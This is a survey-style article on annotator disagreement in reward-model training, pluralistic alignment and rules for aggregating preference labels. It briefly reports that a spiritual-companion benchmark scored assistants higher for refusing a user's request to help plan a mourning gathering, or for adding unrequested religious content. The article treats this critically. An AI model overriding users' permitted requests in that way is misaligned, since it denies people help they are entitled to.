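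The Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels had an AUROC of 0.458 on MultiPref, and the one trained on all labels had 0.438. Two much larger public reward models, Skywork and NVIDIA's Nemotron, did not beat chance either, with AUROCs of 0.494 and 0.400. Values below 0.5 mean that divisive pairs tended to have wider reward gaps than pairs annotators agreed on. This is probably because the gap depends on how visibly the responses differ. Responses of 356 and 53 words differ a great deal, which is also why people split over them.

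In the earlier 70–30 example, a Bradley–Terry model recovered the vote exactly because it could fit the labels for that item. On a new item, the network has to predict the vote from the text.

An older test found that a reward model's predictions partly reflect how people's preferences divide. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin et al., 2024) asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs, then compared the average estimate with the predictions of a widely used reward model. The correlation was 0.802 for prompts with a single correct answer and 0.572 for open-ended prompts with several. However, the annotators were guessing at other people's preferences, and the study did not collect actual votes.

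### Predicting a spread of opinion

If one number per response is too little, a model can predict two. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that outputs a mean and a variance, in five steps:

1. For each response, the network outputs a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. The mean represents the average opinion of the response, and σ represents how widely opinions vary.
2. The difference between the scores of A and B then follows a normal distribution with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. The correlation ρ allows for the fact that a person tends to judge similar responses alike. Its value depends on the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, and it plays a part only in training.
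3. Fixed cut-offs turn differences into labels. A difference within 0.5 of zero is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference.
4. Training adjusts the network until the predicted share of each label is as close as possible to the share that annotators gave.
5. To detect divisive pairs, the researchers compute |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), having tuned the weight λ on separate data. A low value marks a pair as divisive.

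Suppose the mean gap is 0.5 in favour of A, and ρ is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that half of annotators will slightly prefer A and half will call a tie. If both are 1, it predicts that 24% will significantly prefer A, 26% slightly prefer A, 26% call a tie, 16% slightly prefer B and 8% significantly prefer B. An ordinary reward model would give the same gap in both cases.

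*Distributional Preference Learning* used an earlier model of this type in 2023, but its training ignored ties and the strength of each preference. The new version was better at both choosing the response that annotators preferred and detecting divisive pairs.

For HelpSteer2, which has individual ratings, Zhang and colleagues also trained a five-class model that predicts what share of annotators will give a response each score from 1 to 5. They measure divisiveness by multiplying the predicted shares for 1 and 5. The product is 0.09 if the model predicts that 30% of annotators will give a 1 and 30% a 5, and zero if it predicts that nobody will give a 1.

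| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier version | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new version | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five classes | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

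The new mean-and-variance model detects divergence better than chance without losing accuracy. But even its best result, 0.648, means that about 35% of the time it ranks a pair on which annotators agree as more divisive than one on which they diverge. The model is therefore too unreliable to judge a single item, but it can help sort a large collection.

Zhang and colleagues used the five-class model in this way to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark on which a language model judges the answers. Among the 50 most divisive prompts, 21 raised the question of whether to comply, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. In six cases, one model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred the other response in five. On MultiPref, a similar judge declared a winner for 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which people agreed. Such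 a benchmark penalises models that refuse or ask for clarification when people disagree about the best response.

The five-class model's lead on HelpSteer2 may come from the shape of its predictions. If half of annotators give a response 1 and half give it 5, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2. A normal distribution with those values peaks at 3, a score that nobody gave. The five-class model can represent the split because it predicts a separate share for each score. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction on shape. Its model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a possible score for a response. Repeating this many times produces a distribution that can have any number of peaks. The number of peaks tended to rise with disagreement among repeated human labels, though part of the spread could still reflect the model's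 uncertainty about the text rather than a division among people.

### A variance without a scale

Learned variances have a further problem when the data contain only choices. In a standard mean-and-variance model, the probability of preferring A is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiply every mean and every standard deviation by 3, and the fraction stays the same. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that comparisons therefore cannot determine the scale of the means and variances. Adding a constant to every mean changes nothing either. The model of Zhang and colleagues partly avoids the problem, because its fixed cut-offs between slight and significant preferences supply a scale. A dataset of plain choices has no such cut-offs.

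Fang and colleagues propose adding two yes-or-no judgements about single responses: whether the response clears a low bar τ₁, and whether it clears a higher bar τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the probabilities of clearing each bar. Then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Two bars are enough to find a response's mean and standard deviation because they give two equations for the two unknowns. For example, with bars at 0 and 1, if a response has an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 50% chance of clearing the high one, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the chances are 69% and 50%, z₁ is 0.5, so the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

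In the experiments, the extra judgements came from an existing reward model or a language model judge rather than from people. They raised the RewardBench accuracy of reward models trained on MultiPref from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, though some of that gain probably comes from the extra information about quality rather than from a better estimate of variance. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, two of the anchored models trained on MultiPref scored 56.3% and 58.2%, below the 59.3% of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, but anchored models trained on HelpSteer3 scored higher than the models they were compared with. The proof by Fang and colleagues shows how to fix the scale, but to learn how much people disagree, a developer would need many people to judge whether each response meets the thresholds.

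### The case for treating disagreement as noise

Many researchers still treat disagreement as noise around a right answer, with good reason. People contradict themselves within days, and they apply fairly similar standards to some qualities. *Poolwise* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.62 for a single HelpSteer2 annotator's helpfulness ratings, measured against the other annotators' ratings, and 0.63 for correctness. If a right answer exists, it makes sense to identify the reliable annotators and trust them more.

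*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each comparison has one true preference. It estimates the true preferences and each annotator's reliability together, then gives contested pairs less weight in training. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each of 227 MultiPref annotators, while *PLC-DPO* (2026) treats each recorded label as correct, flipped or really a tie. The first two approaches beat plain DPO on standard benchmarks. In simulations, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that reward models chose worse responses when more of the training pairs had near-even odds of either response being preferred.

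These results show that discounting contested labels can improve a score, but not that the contested labels were mistakes. *RE-PO* measured its gains on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model picks the winner, and the simulations had a true reward built in. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 39% of the samples in Anthropic's HH dataset as noisy. With only one label per prompt, such a method cannot tell a mistake from a minority preference.

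MultiPref allows a rough test of whether experts and crowdworkers have different preferences, because two of each judged every pair. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. This looks like a difference between the groups, but noise could also produce it. If all four annotators leaned toward the same response and each independently chose it with probability 0.8, with no ties, the two groups would choose opposite winners on 11% of such pairs. Jha also found that expert and crowd labels ranked the dataset's six models identically. This would happen if noise cancelled out over thousands of items, but with only six models, a real difference between the groups could also leave the ranking unchanged.

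The findings of Zhang and colleagues count against the simplest version of the noise view, in which slips are equally common on every item. If that were true, no model could predict from the text which pairs would divide people, but the distributional models can, though only weakly. Another version is that people may waver more on close or difficult pairs, which a model could learn to recognise. This fits less well with the strong opposing preferences on 11% and 15% of pairs, since wavering over a close call should mostly produce slight preferences. But strong preferences can also be unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one response much better failed to prefer it again in 12 of 46 cases.

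Noise does not always cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings of how harmful prompts were and found that the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings averaging 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Excluding highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this link may be an artefact of the scale, since a person who rates everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if inconsistent annotators really are more lenient, collecting more labels of the same kind will not remove the bias.

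MultiPref's annotators could judge the divisive pairs again to test directly whether dissent reflects a stable taste or value. If it does, then on pairs where three people chose one response and one chose the other, the lone dissenter should repeat the original choice nearly every time. If all four annotators instead share a leaning and each follows it 80% of the time, the dissenter should repeat that choice in fewer than a quarter of cases.

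## What a model should do when people disagree

If the dissenting annotators made the same choices again, that would show they really wanted something different, but the developer would still have to decide what the model should say to people like them.

Suppose 70% of people want a secular reply to the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss", with sympathy and perhaps a suggestion to see a friend or a counsellor, and 30% want one that mentions God, prayer or mourning rites. Standard preference training with a weak KL penalty would produce the secular reply almost every time. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three other ways a model could respond: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism.

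### Three kinds of pluralism

In politics, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues apply the term to the reasonable answers to a prompt x. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a sizeable part of the population would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, such as safety rules. The window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers, and a model is Overton-pluralistic if it outputs exactly the answers in W(x), either separately or combined in one response.

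The mourner would then get a reply that mentions friends, counselling, prayer and mourning rites together. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, judge such a reply by two measures. Coverage is the share of the reasonable answers that the model gives, and validity is the share of the model's answers that are reasonable. Both are needed because a model could raise its coverage by adding answers indiscriminately. If there are four reasonable answers and the model gives five answers, three of them reasonable, coverage is 3/4 and validity is 3/5.

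A list of options may be a poor response to someone whose mother has just died. On factual questions, a list can make a weak case look as strong as a good one, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. It is also hard to decide which answers are reasonable enough to include, since "It was God's will" consoles some mourners and appals others.

A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to a set of attributes, such as faiths, political outlooks or nationalities, if its response to a prompt faithfully reflects whichever attribute from the set it is given. For example, it might suggest having a Mass said when asked for a Catholic reply, but would not mention God when asked for a secular one. The definition doesn't specify how the model should respond when no attribute is given.

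Labelling a user as a member of a group can change a model's behaviour a lot without making it match what that group wants. Suppose 60% of religious users want a reply about a loss to mention faith. The model mentions it 10% of the time by default and 100% of the time when told the user is religious. The label raises the model's rate by 90 percentage points, but the gap between that rate and 60% shrinks only from 50 points to 40. Wu and Bodhwani recommend comparing these two gaps, because a model may respond to a label with a stereotype.

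Fidelity to a faith can also conflict with what a user asks for. In one case from *JaleesBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants as spiritual company, a user found her mother dead eleven days ago. She wants help with a large fortieth-day gathering that her aunts are planning, and she has not stated her faith. An assistant called Ansari consoled her but refused to help organise a gathering for wailing, explaining that Islam prohibits it, and scored +1. Gemma-4-31B helped to plan the event and scored −1. In another case, a practising Muslim asked for advice on hair extensions without the religious angle, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +1 for including it anyway. In both cases, an assistant scored +1 for putting a tradition ahead of the user's latest request. The aunts may well consider themselves faithful too, so even identifying the user's faith correctly might not determine a single right reply.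 Sorensen and colleagues accept that people who share an attribute can disagree, and suggest that an Overton window may suit such cases.

A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if, for every prompt, it gives each response as often as that population would. In the example, it would give the secular reply 70% of the time and the religious one 30% of the time, regardless of who was asking. A random user would get the kind of reply they prefer with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, compared with 0.7 if the model always gave the secular reply. Matching the population therefore serves mourners worse on average than ignoring the minority, although both groups sometimes get the reply they prefer. It makes more sense for simulating a population or piloting a survey, the uses Sorensen and colleagues have in mind. They warn that such a model would also repeat harmful opinions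 as often as people hold them.

The replies people would give to a bereaved person may differ from the replies they would want to receive. Someone devout might leave religion out of a message to a stranger but still want strangers to include it when writing to them. Preference datasets record a third thing, which is the response an annotator picked from those on the screen.

### What trained models do

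Sorensen and colleagues compared the answers of several models, before and after alignment training, with people's answers to multiple-choice survey questions. Training moved the models further from the distribution of people's answers in every case except GPT-3 on a personality test. For Gemma 7B, the distance from Americans' answers to a survey of world opinions rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match.

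Lake and colleagues (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, offer a more favourable explanation for the loss of variety. Where a base model gives a different short reply each time, a trained model tends to combine the content of several such replies in one longer response. This cannot explain the multiple-choice results, since a model that must pick one option cannot combine several, but it is plausible for a prompt like the mourner's. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to combine perspectives in this way.

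The longer response may still leave religion out. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 questions about topics such as grief, marriage and forgiveness. On average, only 8.4% of the answers mentioned a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader. In a survey of 1,125 Americans, respondents on average said that an answer would "maybe" refer to religion.

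That comparison exaggerates the problem, because the team picked the 150 questions with the largest mismatch from a pool of 343. Respondents also rated questions that might come up between two ordinary people, which is weak evidence of what they want from a model. The scoring looks strict in places. One of the answers printed as an example of silence about religion recommends talking to a "spiritual advisor". The paper also contradicts itself on grief, placing it in one passage among the themes where models mention religion more and in another among those where they mention it least. Wingate and colleagues suggest that a model could present religion as one possible path, or ask whether the user would like that perspective. The first option is a modest form of Overton pluralism, and the second lets the user steer.

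### One answer each, or one for everybody

Personalisation aims for replies that suit a particular user. It may use the same techniques as steering, but success depends on that user's own judgement, which the model may have to infer from earlier conversations. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a separate goal. A model can predict one user well without representing a population's disagreements, and can match a population without suiting any particular user. The model can also guess wrong about a user. For example, someone who once asked about church services may have stopped believing after a bereavement.

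Even a model that correctly guesses what a user wants to hear can cause a problem. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that a model which agrees with every user looks diverse across the population, although no user ever meets a different view. They want disagreement to stay visible within a conversation. This worry seems slight when a mourner asks for comfort, but it matters more if the mourner writes that the death was all their own fault.

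A developer could instead look for a single reply that does best by everyone, and would then need a rule for "best". Suppose people could score three replies from 0 to 10:

| Reply | Each of the 70% | Each of the 30% | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 3 |
| Religious | 2 | 9 | 4.1 | 2 |
| Sympathy, then a question about what would help | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 6 |

A utilitarian objective maximises total welfare and picks the secular reply. An objective that looks only at the worst-off group picks the reply with the question. Sorensen and colleagues give a formula that covers both, where jᵢ is person i's score and n is the number of people:

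w = ((1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

When α = 0, the formula gives the average score. As α rises, low scores count for more, and in the limit only the lowest score counts. At α = 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is 6.5 for the secular reply and 6.7 for the question, so moderate concern for the worse-off is enough to change the winner.

Either objective can favour the wrong reply if people use the scale differently. If one point on the religious users' scale stood for twice as much satisfaction as one point on other users' scale, total welfare would favour the question too. The worst-off rule can also let a small group that dislikes nearly everything decide the reply for everyone else.

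### The data each goal needs

| Goal | Labels per item | Annotator identity | Group membership | Strength of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Several, on whether each reply is acceptable | Not needed | Only for a separate window per group | Not needed |
| Steerable | Several from each group | Not needed | Needed, or a stated value | Not needed |
| Distributional | Many, from a representative sample | Not needed | Useful for reweighting | Not needed |
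| Personalisation | One is enough | Needed, with many labels per person | Useful for new users | Useful |
| Total welfare | Several, from a representative sample | Useful for aligning people's scales | Useful for reweighting | Needed, on a common scale |
| Worst-off group | Several from each group | Useful for aligning people's scales | Needed | Needed, on a common scale |

PRISM suits personalisation because it includes identifiers and ratings, but it has only one annotator per prompt, so it cannot show how a population divides over a reply. The shared prompts in Community Alignment can show this, but only roughly. If 30% of people favour a reply, an estimate from ten annotators has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The 104 judgements per conversation in DICES-350 would reduce that to 4.5 points, but they concern safety. For Overton pluralism, the acceptability question Chua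 and colleagues asked their Malaysian participants is more suitable than a forced choice, though they had only three people per prompt.

### Whose judgements count

All these goals refer to "people" or "the population", and Wu and Bodhwani argue that a claim of pluralism means little without a specified population. They distinguish between an undivided population, a country or region, and a subgroup defined by social or demographic attributes.

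Whether a model appears to match users' preferences can depend on how those users are grouped. Suppose half of users are religious, and 80% of religious users and 20% of the others want a reply to mention faith, so 50% want it overall. A model that mentions faith to 20% of the religious users and 80% of the others matches that overall figure but is off by 60 points in each group. Comparing smaller groups exposes such errors, but each group contains fewer respondents, so the estimates are noisier.

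Wu and Bodhwani found 29 works that stated both a goal and an observed human reference. Some works contained several such pairings, for a total of 38: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and 4 Overton. All four Overton pairings treated the population as a single group, so by these criteria nobody had yet measured whether a model covers the replies that a particular country or subgroup finds reasonable.

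The mourner's prompt is also difficult because the people whose labels train the model are mostly paid annotators who are not grieving and have to guess what would comfort someone who is.

### Should preferences be combined at all?

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, reasons in four steps:

1. No way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral between values.
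2. A model trained on combined preferences suits an average user who may not exist.
3. Personalisation would help people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off.
4. Its dangers are manageable if developers limit what may vary.

Gârbacea draws the first premise from Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule for merging individual rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem does not apply directly to RLHF, but the premise is sound without it. The premise also applies to the limits in step 4, which somebody has to set for everyone.

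The second premise holds for a single question, where a model that nearly always gives the majority's answer serves the majority very well. It doesn't hold over many questions, because fewer people are in the majority every time. If 60% of people share the majority taste on each of three unrelated matters, only about 22% share it on all three. The third premise is the weakest because it leaves out the harms of lost privacy, wrong guesses and manipulation, all of which Gârbacea discusses later in the paper.

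Critics also object that preferences are too unstable to learn. Gârbacea replies that some preferences, such as tastes in style, are steadier than others, and that a model should treat steady and unsteady preferences differently. That is reasonable, but people who repeat only 68% of their choices after three days will have to supply many labels before a model can tell which of their preferences are steady.

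Gârbacea's best reply to the dangers is to limit what may vary between users. Style and length may vary freely, while facts and safety rules stay the same for everyone. Responses on value-laden or emotionally charged matters may vary only with safeguards such as transparency and user control. The mourner's prompt belongs in this last group, so a model should not infer a faith and act on it without telling the user. Gârbacea also wants personalised models to keep exposing users to other views, which partly answers Vishwarupe and colleagues.

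Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, think that some preferences should not be served at all, however well a model learns them. They first argue that what people reward differs from what they want on reflection, since people say they value accuracy but give feedback that favours agreement. They add that many common values do harm, citing an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide believe a proper upbringing requires physical punishment. Third, they argue that some goals have standards independent of anyone's preferences. Accuracy is judged against the facts, competence against outcomes, honesty against the model's own estimates, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably. They conclude that developers should train for competence within the limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and allow pluralism only in behaviour that meets all four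 standards.

The gap between approval and accuracy is well documented, but the evidence for harmful majority values is more mixed. Roughly nine in ten respondents in four Arab countries say that getting jobs through connections is common. Kazeev and Phan count this as a local preference, but people can report a practice without approving of it.

A bigger difficulty is that the floor does not clearly exclude the values it was meant to exclude. Kazeev and Phan count over 130 jurisdictions where hitting children at home is lawful, and a model could give advice on it without stating a falsehood. Competence would rule out such advice if success were measured by the child's health, but they leave the choice of measure to pluralism where people dispute the goal.

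They reply to the charge that their floor is merely Western by arguing that a goal should be judged by whether it has an outside standard, wherever the idea came from, and that almost any project depends on accurate information and predictable rules. This is convincing for accuracy but less so for lawfulness, because the rules themselves may be unjust. Many pluralists accept limits anyway. Sorensen and colleagues include them in the definition of a reasonable answer, and Zhang and colleagues say in the Community Alignment paper that they do not recommend steering models to any and all preferences. Much of the disagreement is about whether limits or representation should come first.

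The floor permits both kinds of reply to the mourner but restricts the wording. A model may say that many Christians expect to meet their dead again, but it may not state as fact that they will unless its own estimates support that. It also may not say "there was nothing you could have done" without grounds. Kazeev and Phan rule out kind lies but allow the model to choose emphasis and timing as an honest doctor would.

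Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should openly choose a rule for combining people's judgements, with the help of social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. They note that developers already combine judgements, usually without saying how. In one of their examples, three established voting rules produce three different winners from the same 23 ballots. Rules also differ in how easily people can manipulate them. If three annotators honestly rate a response 3, 6 and 6, the average is 5. The first annotator can lower the average to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6.

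A developer can accept this argument without settling on one compromise answer. Conitzer and colleagues discuss rules that select several winners, which a model could list in one response, and rules that output probabilities. They also consider building separate systems for different groups, though this might divide people unnecessarily or bring the systems into conflict.

Gârbacea could object that every collective rule leaves losers, and Kazeev and Phan do object that a fair procedure can endorse bad values. The best answer to both is that some decisions have to be made collectively. Somebody has to write the limits on personalisation and interpret the floor, and Kazeev and Phan want the floor published and open to challenge. However, social choice theory cannot determine who should have a vote. Conitzer and colleagues offer several options, including representative samples and elected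 delegates, but do not choose among them.

A shared decision is also unavoidable when a new user's first message is "I'm struggling with a loss", because a personalised model has no information about them yet. It could ask about faith, but some mourners would welcome the question and others would find it intrusive, so the developer has to weigh one group against the other before the conversation starts.

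## Combining labels across annotators and prompts

Developers also weigh annotators' preferences against each other during training, whenever several annotators have labelled the same item and the loss requires a single signal. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes the usual practice as taking a majority vote or merging rankings, then fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Other aggregation rules can produce different winners from the same labels.

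### One item, ten annotators

Suppose ten annotators rate two responses, A and B, from 1 to 5. Seven give A a 4 and B a 3, and the other three give A a 1 and B a 5.

| Rule | What enters training | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One comparison, A over B | Same as if all ten had preferred A |
| Averaged ratings | One comparison, B (3.6) over A (3.1) | Same as if all ten had preferred B |
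| Every label kept | Seven comparisons for A, three for B | Gap of 0.85 in A's favour |
| Soft label | One comparison, 70% for A and 30% for B | Gap of 0.85 in A's favour |
| One label at random | One comparison, for A with probability 0.7 | Depends on the draw |
| Full consensus only | Nothing | None |
| Reliability weighting | One comparison | Depends on whom the model trusts |

Majority vote and averaging can disagree because only averaging uses the strength of each preference. If seven annotators prefer A by one point each and three prefer B by four points each, A wins the majority vote, but B wins on average, with 12 points in total to A's 7. B should win if the three annotators strongly prefer it, but perhaps not if they just tend to use the ends of the scale.

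A soft label replaces the winner with the share of votes. If s is the share for A and d is the gap r(x, A) − r(x, B), the loss is

L = −[s ln σ(d) + (1 − s) ln σ(−d)]

This loss is lowest when σ(d) = s, which gives a gap of 0.85 for a 70–30 split. Keeping all ten labels makes the loss ten times as large but leaves the minimum in the same place. The factor of ten matters when items have different numbers of labels, because an item with ten labels then has ten times the weight in training of an item with one. In HelpSteer2, where contested items received two extra ratings, keeping every label would give those items more weight than the rest.

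A single label drawn at random has the same effect on training, on average, as the soft label, but with more noise. A developer who can afford ten labels may therefore do better to label ten similar items once each than one item ten times. However, one label per item doesn't show which items people disagree on.

Consensus filtering discards a lot of data even when annotators want the same thing. If ten annotators share a preference and each follows it 80% of the time, they will be unanimous on only about 11% of items. The reward model must still score responses to the kinds of prompt the filter removed, by extrapolating from easier ones.

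### Soft labels from graded choices

In *FGD-Align*, Pan, Yu and colleagues built a soft label that also reflects how strong each preference is. They convert each annotator's judgement to a number, from 0.1 for "B is clearly better" to 0.9 for "A is clearly better". They then rank the annotators by how close they are to a robust estimate of the consensus, and give less weight to those further away. The weighted result replaces s in a DPO version of the loss above.

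For the ten annotators, each of the seven majority judgements becomes 0.7 and each of the three dissenting ones becomes 0.1. A plain average would be 0.52, almost a tie. With the paper's settings, the three dissenters carry about 11% of the weight instead of 30%, and the soft label is about 0.62. Pan and colleagues present the method as preserving minority preferences, and it does preserve more of them than a majority vote, but it also gives annotators less weight for disagreeing with the others.

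A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained in this way favoured the right response on 90.0% of 200 MultiPref items with high agreement, against 79.5% for DPO trained on majority labels. Training with the same soft label for every item did worse than either (71.0% to 74.0%), which suggests that the gain comes from varying the label with the annotators' agreement. The model trained on varying labels was also better at telling agreed items from divisive ones, with an AUROC of 0.812 against 0.751 for DPO, although it had already scored 0.726 before this training.

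On divisive items, the paper's main measure gives full marks for a predicted probability of 0.5. That is the wrong target for a 70–30 split, because a model that correctly predicts 0.7 would score lower than one that predicts 0.5.

Pan and colleagues also compared majority vote with three other voting rules, using labels from four language models. Accuracy ranged from 78.5% to 81.5%, a difference of six items out of 200. When each model simply picks one of two responses, all four rules select the same winner, so the difference probably comes from ties, the use of several criteria, or chance.

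### Trusting some annotators more

The Dawid–Skene model, which dates from 1979, assumes that each item has one right answer and that annotators differ in how often they find it. Fitting it takes four steps:

1. Take the majority label on each item as a first guess at the right answer.
2. For each annotator, work out how often they gave each label when each answer was supposedly right. The resulting table is their confusion matrix.
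3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each answer on each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Huang and colleagues apply a version of this to preferences. They average the rates of correct answers on the diagonal of an annotator's matrix to get a single reliability score. They also drop items on which the model predicts a tie, since DPO needs a preferred response.

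In the simplest case, an annotator who is right with probability q adds ln(q/(1 − q)) to the log odds of the answer they chose. If all ten annotators have q = 0.8, the seven votes for A and three for B give odds of 4⁴, or 256 to 1, in favour of A. A soft label would record that 30% of people preferred B, but under this model there is a 99.6% probability that A is right and the three people who chose B made a mistake.

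A minority can outweigh the majority if its annotators are trusted more. If q is 0.9 for the three who chose B and 0.6 for the seven who chose A, B is right with probability 0.98. But annotators earn trust by agreeing with others elsewhere in the dataset, so people who share an unusual taste will tend to look unreliable. At q = 0.5, their votes have no weight. At q = 0.2, the logarithm is negative and a vote for B becomes evidence for A, so a group that consistently wanted the opposite of the majority would add support to the majority's choice.

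*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) allows the same reversal for single comparisons. If p is the probability that the true preference matches the recorded label, and w is the reliability of that comparison, then

P(recorded label) = w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p)

At w = 1, training uses the label as given. At w = 0.5 it ignores the label, and at w = 0 it reverses it. With a free weight for every comparison, the method could fit any data, so it assumes that most labels are correct and penalises departures from that assumption. The labels most likely to be discounted or reversed are those that fit badly with the rest, whether they are mistakes or minority preferences.

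Ghafouri and colleagues suggest measuring annotators' reliability by whether they agree with themselves. The checks include asking again later, rewording the question, and changing the order of the responses. They would then multiply each annotator's part of the loss by a reliability score, which could be the average or the minimum of their scores on these checks. An annotator with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 would get a weight of 0.75 under the average and 0.3 under the minimum. Someone who disagrees with other annotators but has consistent preferences keeps full weight under either version, but the method needs repeated labels.

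*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a cheaper way to check how attentive chatbot users are when they compare responses. Each user chooses between a response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and the system estimates their attentiveness from how often they choose the stronger model's response. An attentive user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless.

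The appropriate rule for combining labels depends on why the developer is asking people for them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgement, annotators who provide evidence, and annotators who have authority over the outcome. It places InstructGPT in the first category, partly because OpenAI used 75% agreement with its researchers as a soft cut-off for applicants. Such a project can reasonably weight annotators by their agreement with the designers. Dawid–Skene suits annotators who provide evidence about a fact. If annotators have authority, giving them less weight because they disagree takes some of that authority away.

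### Five rules compared in training

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained models on the same ratings merged in five ways. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses to prompts about gender. The responses came from a model without safety filtering, which was sometimes told to answer, for example, "as someone who believes in patriarchy". Participants rated each response on five qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings, including 5,475 for toxicity. The 1,761 responses had an average of 3.1 annotators each, and in 85.3% of cases the annotators did not all give the same rating.

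The team formed training pairs from higher- and lower-rated responses and used DPO to train seven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in toxicity score after DPO. The label counts come from the study's design because the paper does not report how many training pairs each rule produced.

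| Rule | Toxicity labels after merging | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings kept | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Averaged ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rating at random | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus only | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did, but it also kept three times as many labels. Random selection differs from keeping all ratings mainly in using fewer of them, and it fell short of that method by 0.096, compared with 0.084 for majority vote. The amount of data could therefore explain the whole advantage over majority vote, as well as much of the poor result for consensus, which left about a twentieth of the labels. The team gave each demographic group the same number of ratings when comparing groups, but it doesn't report equalising the number of labels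 when comparing these methods.

Averaging did much better than majority vote, although both left the same number of labels, so quantity does not explain the difference. One likely reason is that three ratings on a five-point scale often have no most common value, as with 1, 2 and 5, and two annotators who disagree always tie. Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, so for many responses the "majority" was one person's rating. Consistent with this, majority vote and random selection gave similar results. An average of three ratings is also less noisy than any one of them.

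In Ali and colleagues' experiments, averaging the labels worked almost as well as keeping them all, even though averaging removes the disagreement and leaves only the mean. The results therefore do not establish their conclusion that disagreement is a signal worth preserving. We would expect the same result if much of the disagreement were noise that cancels out. A better test would use the same number of training pairs for every aggregation rule and more annotators per response.

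A lower score on the outcome measure means only that GPT-4o-mini found less rudeness, disrespect or threat in the answers. Two experts checked 50 responses and agreed with its scores on toxicity and emotional awareness 85% of the time. The measure does not cover whether the answers were still useful, so a model that politely refused every prompt would score very well. The annotators never judged the trained models, so nobody knows whether the people outvoted under majority rule would prefer a model trained on all ratings. A separate test of general knowledge showed no consistent pattern. Consensus filtering lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score by 5.5 points and raised the smallest model's by 1.3.

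### Rating scales, groups and algorithms

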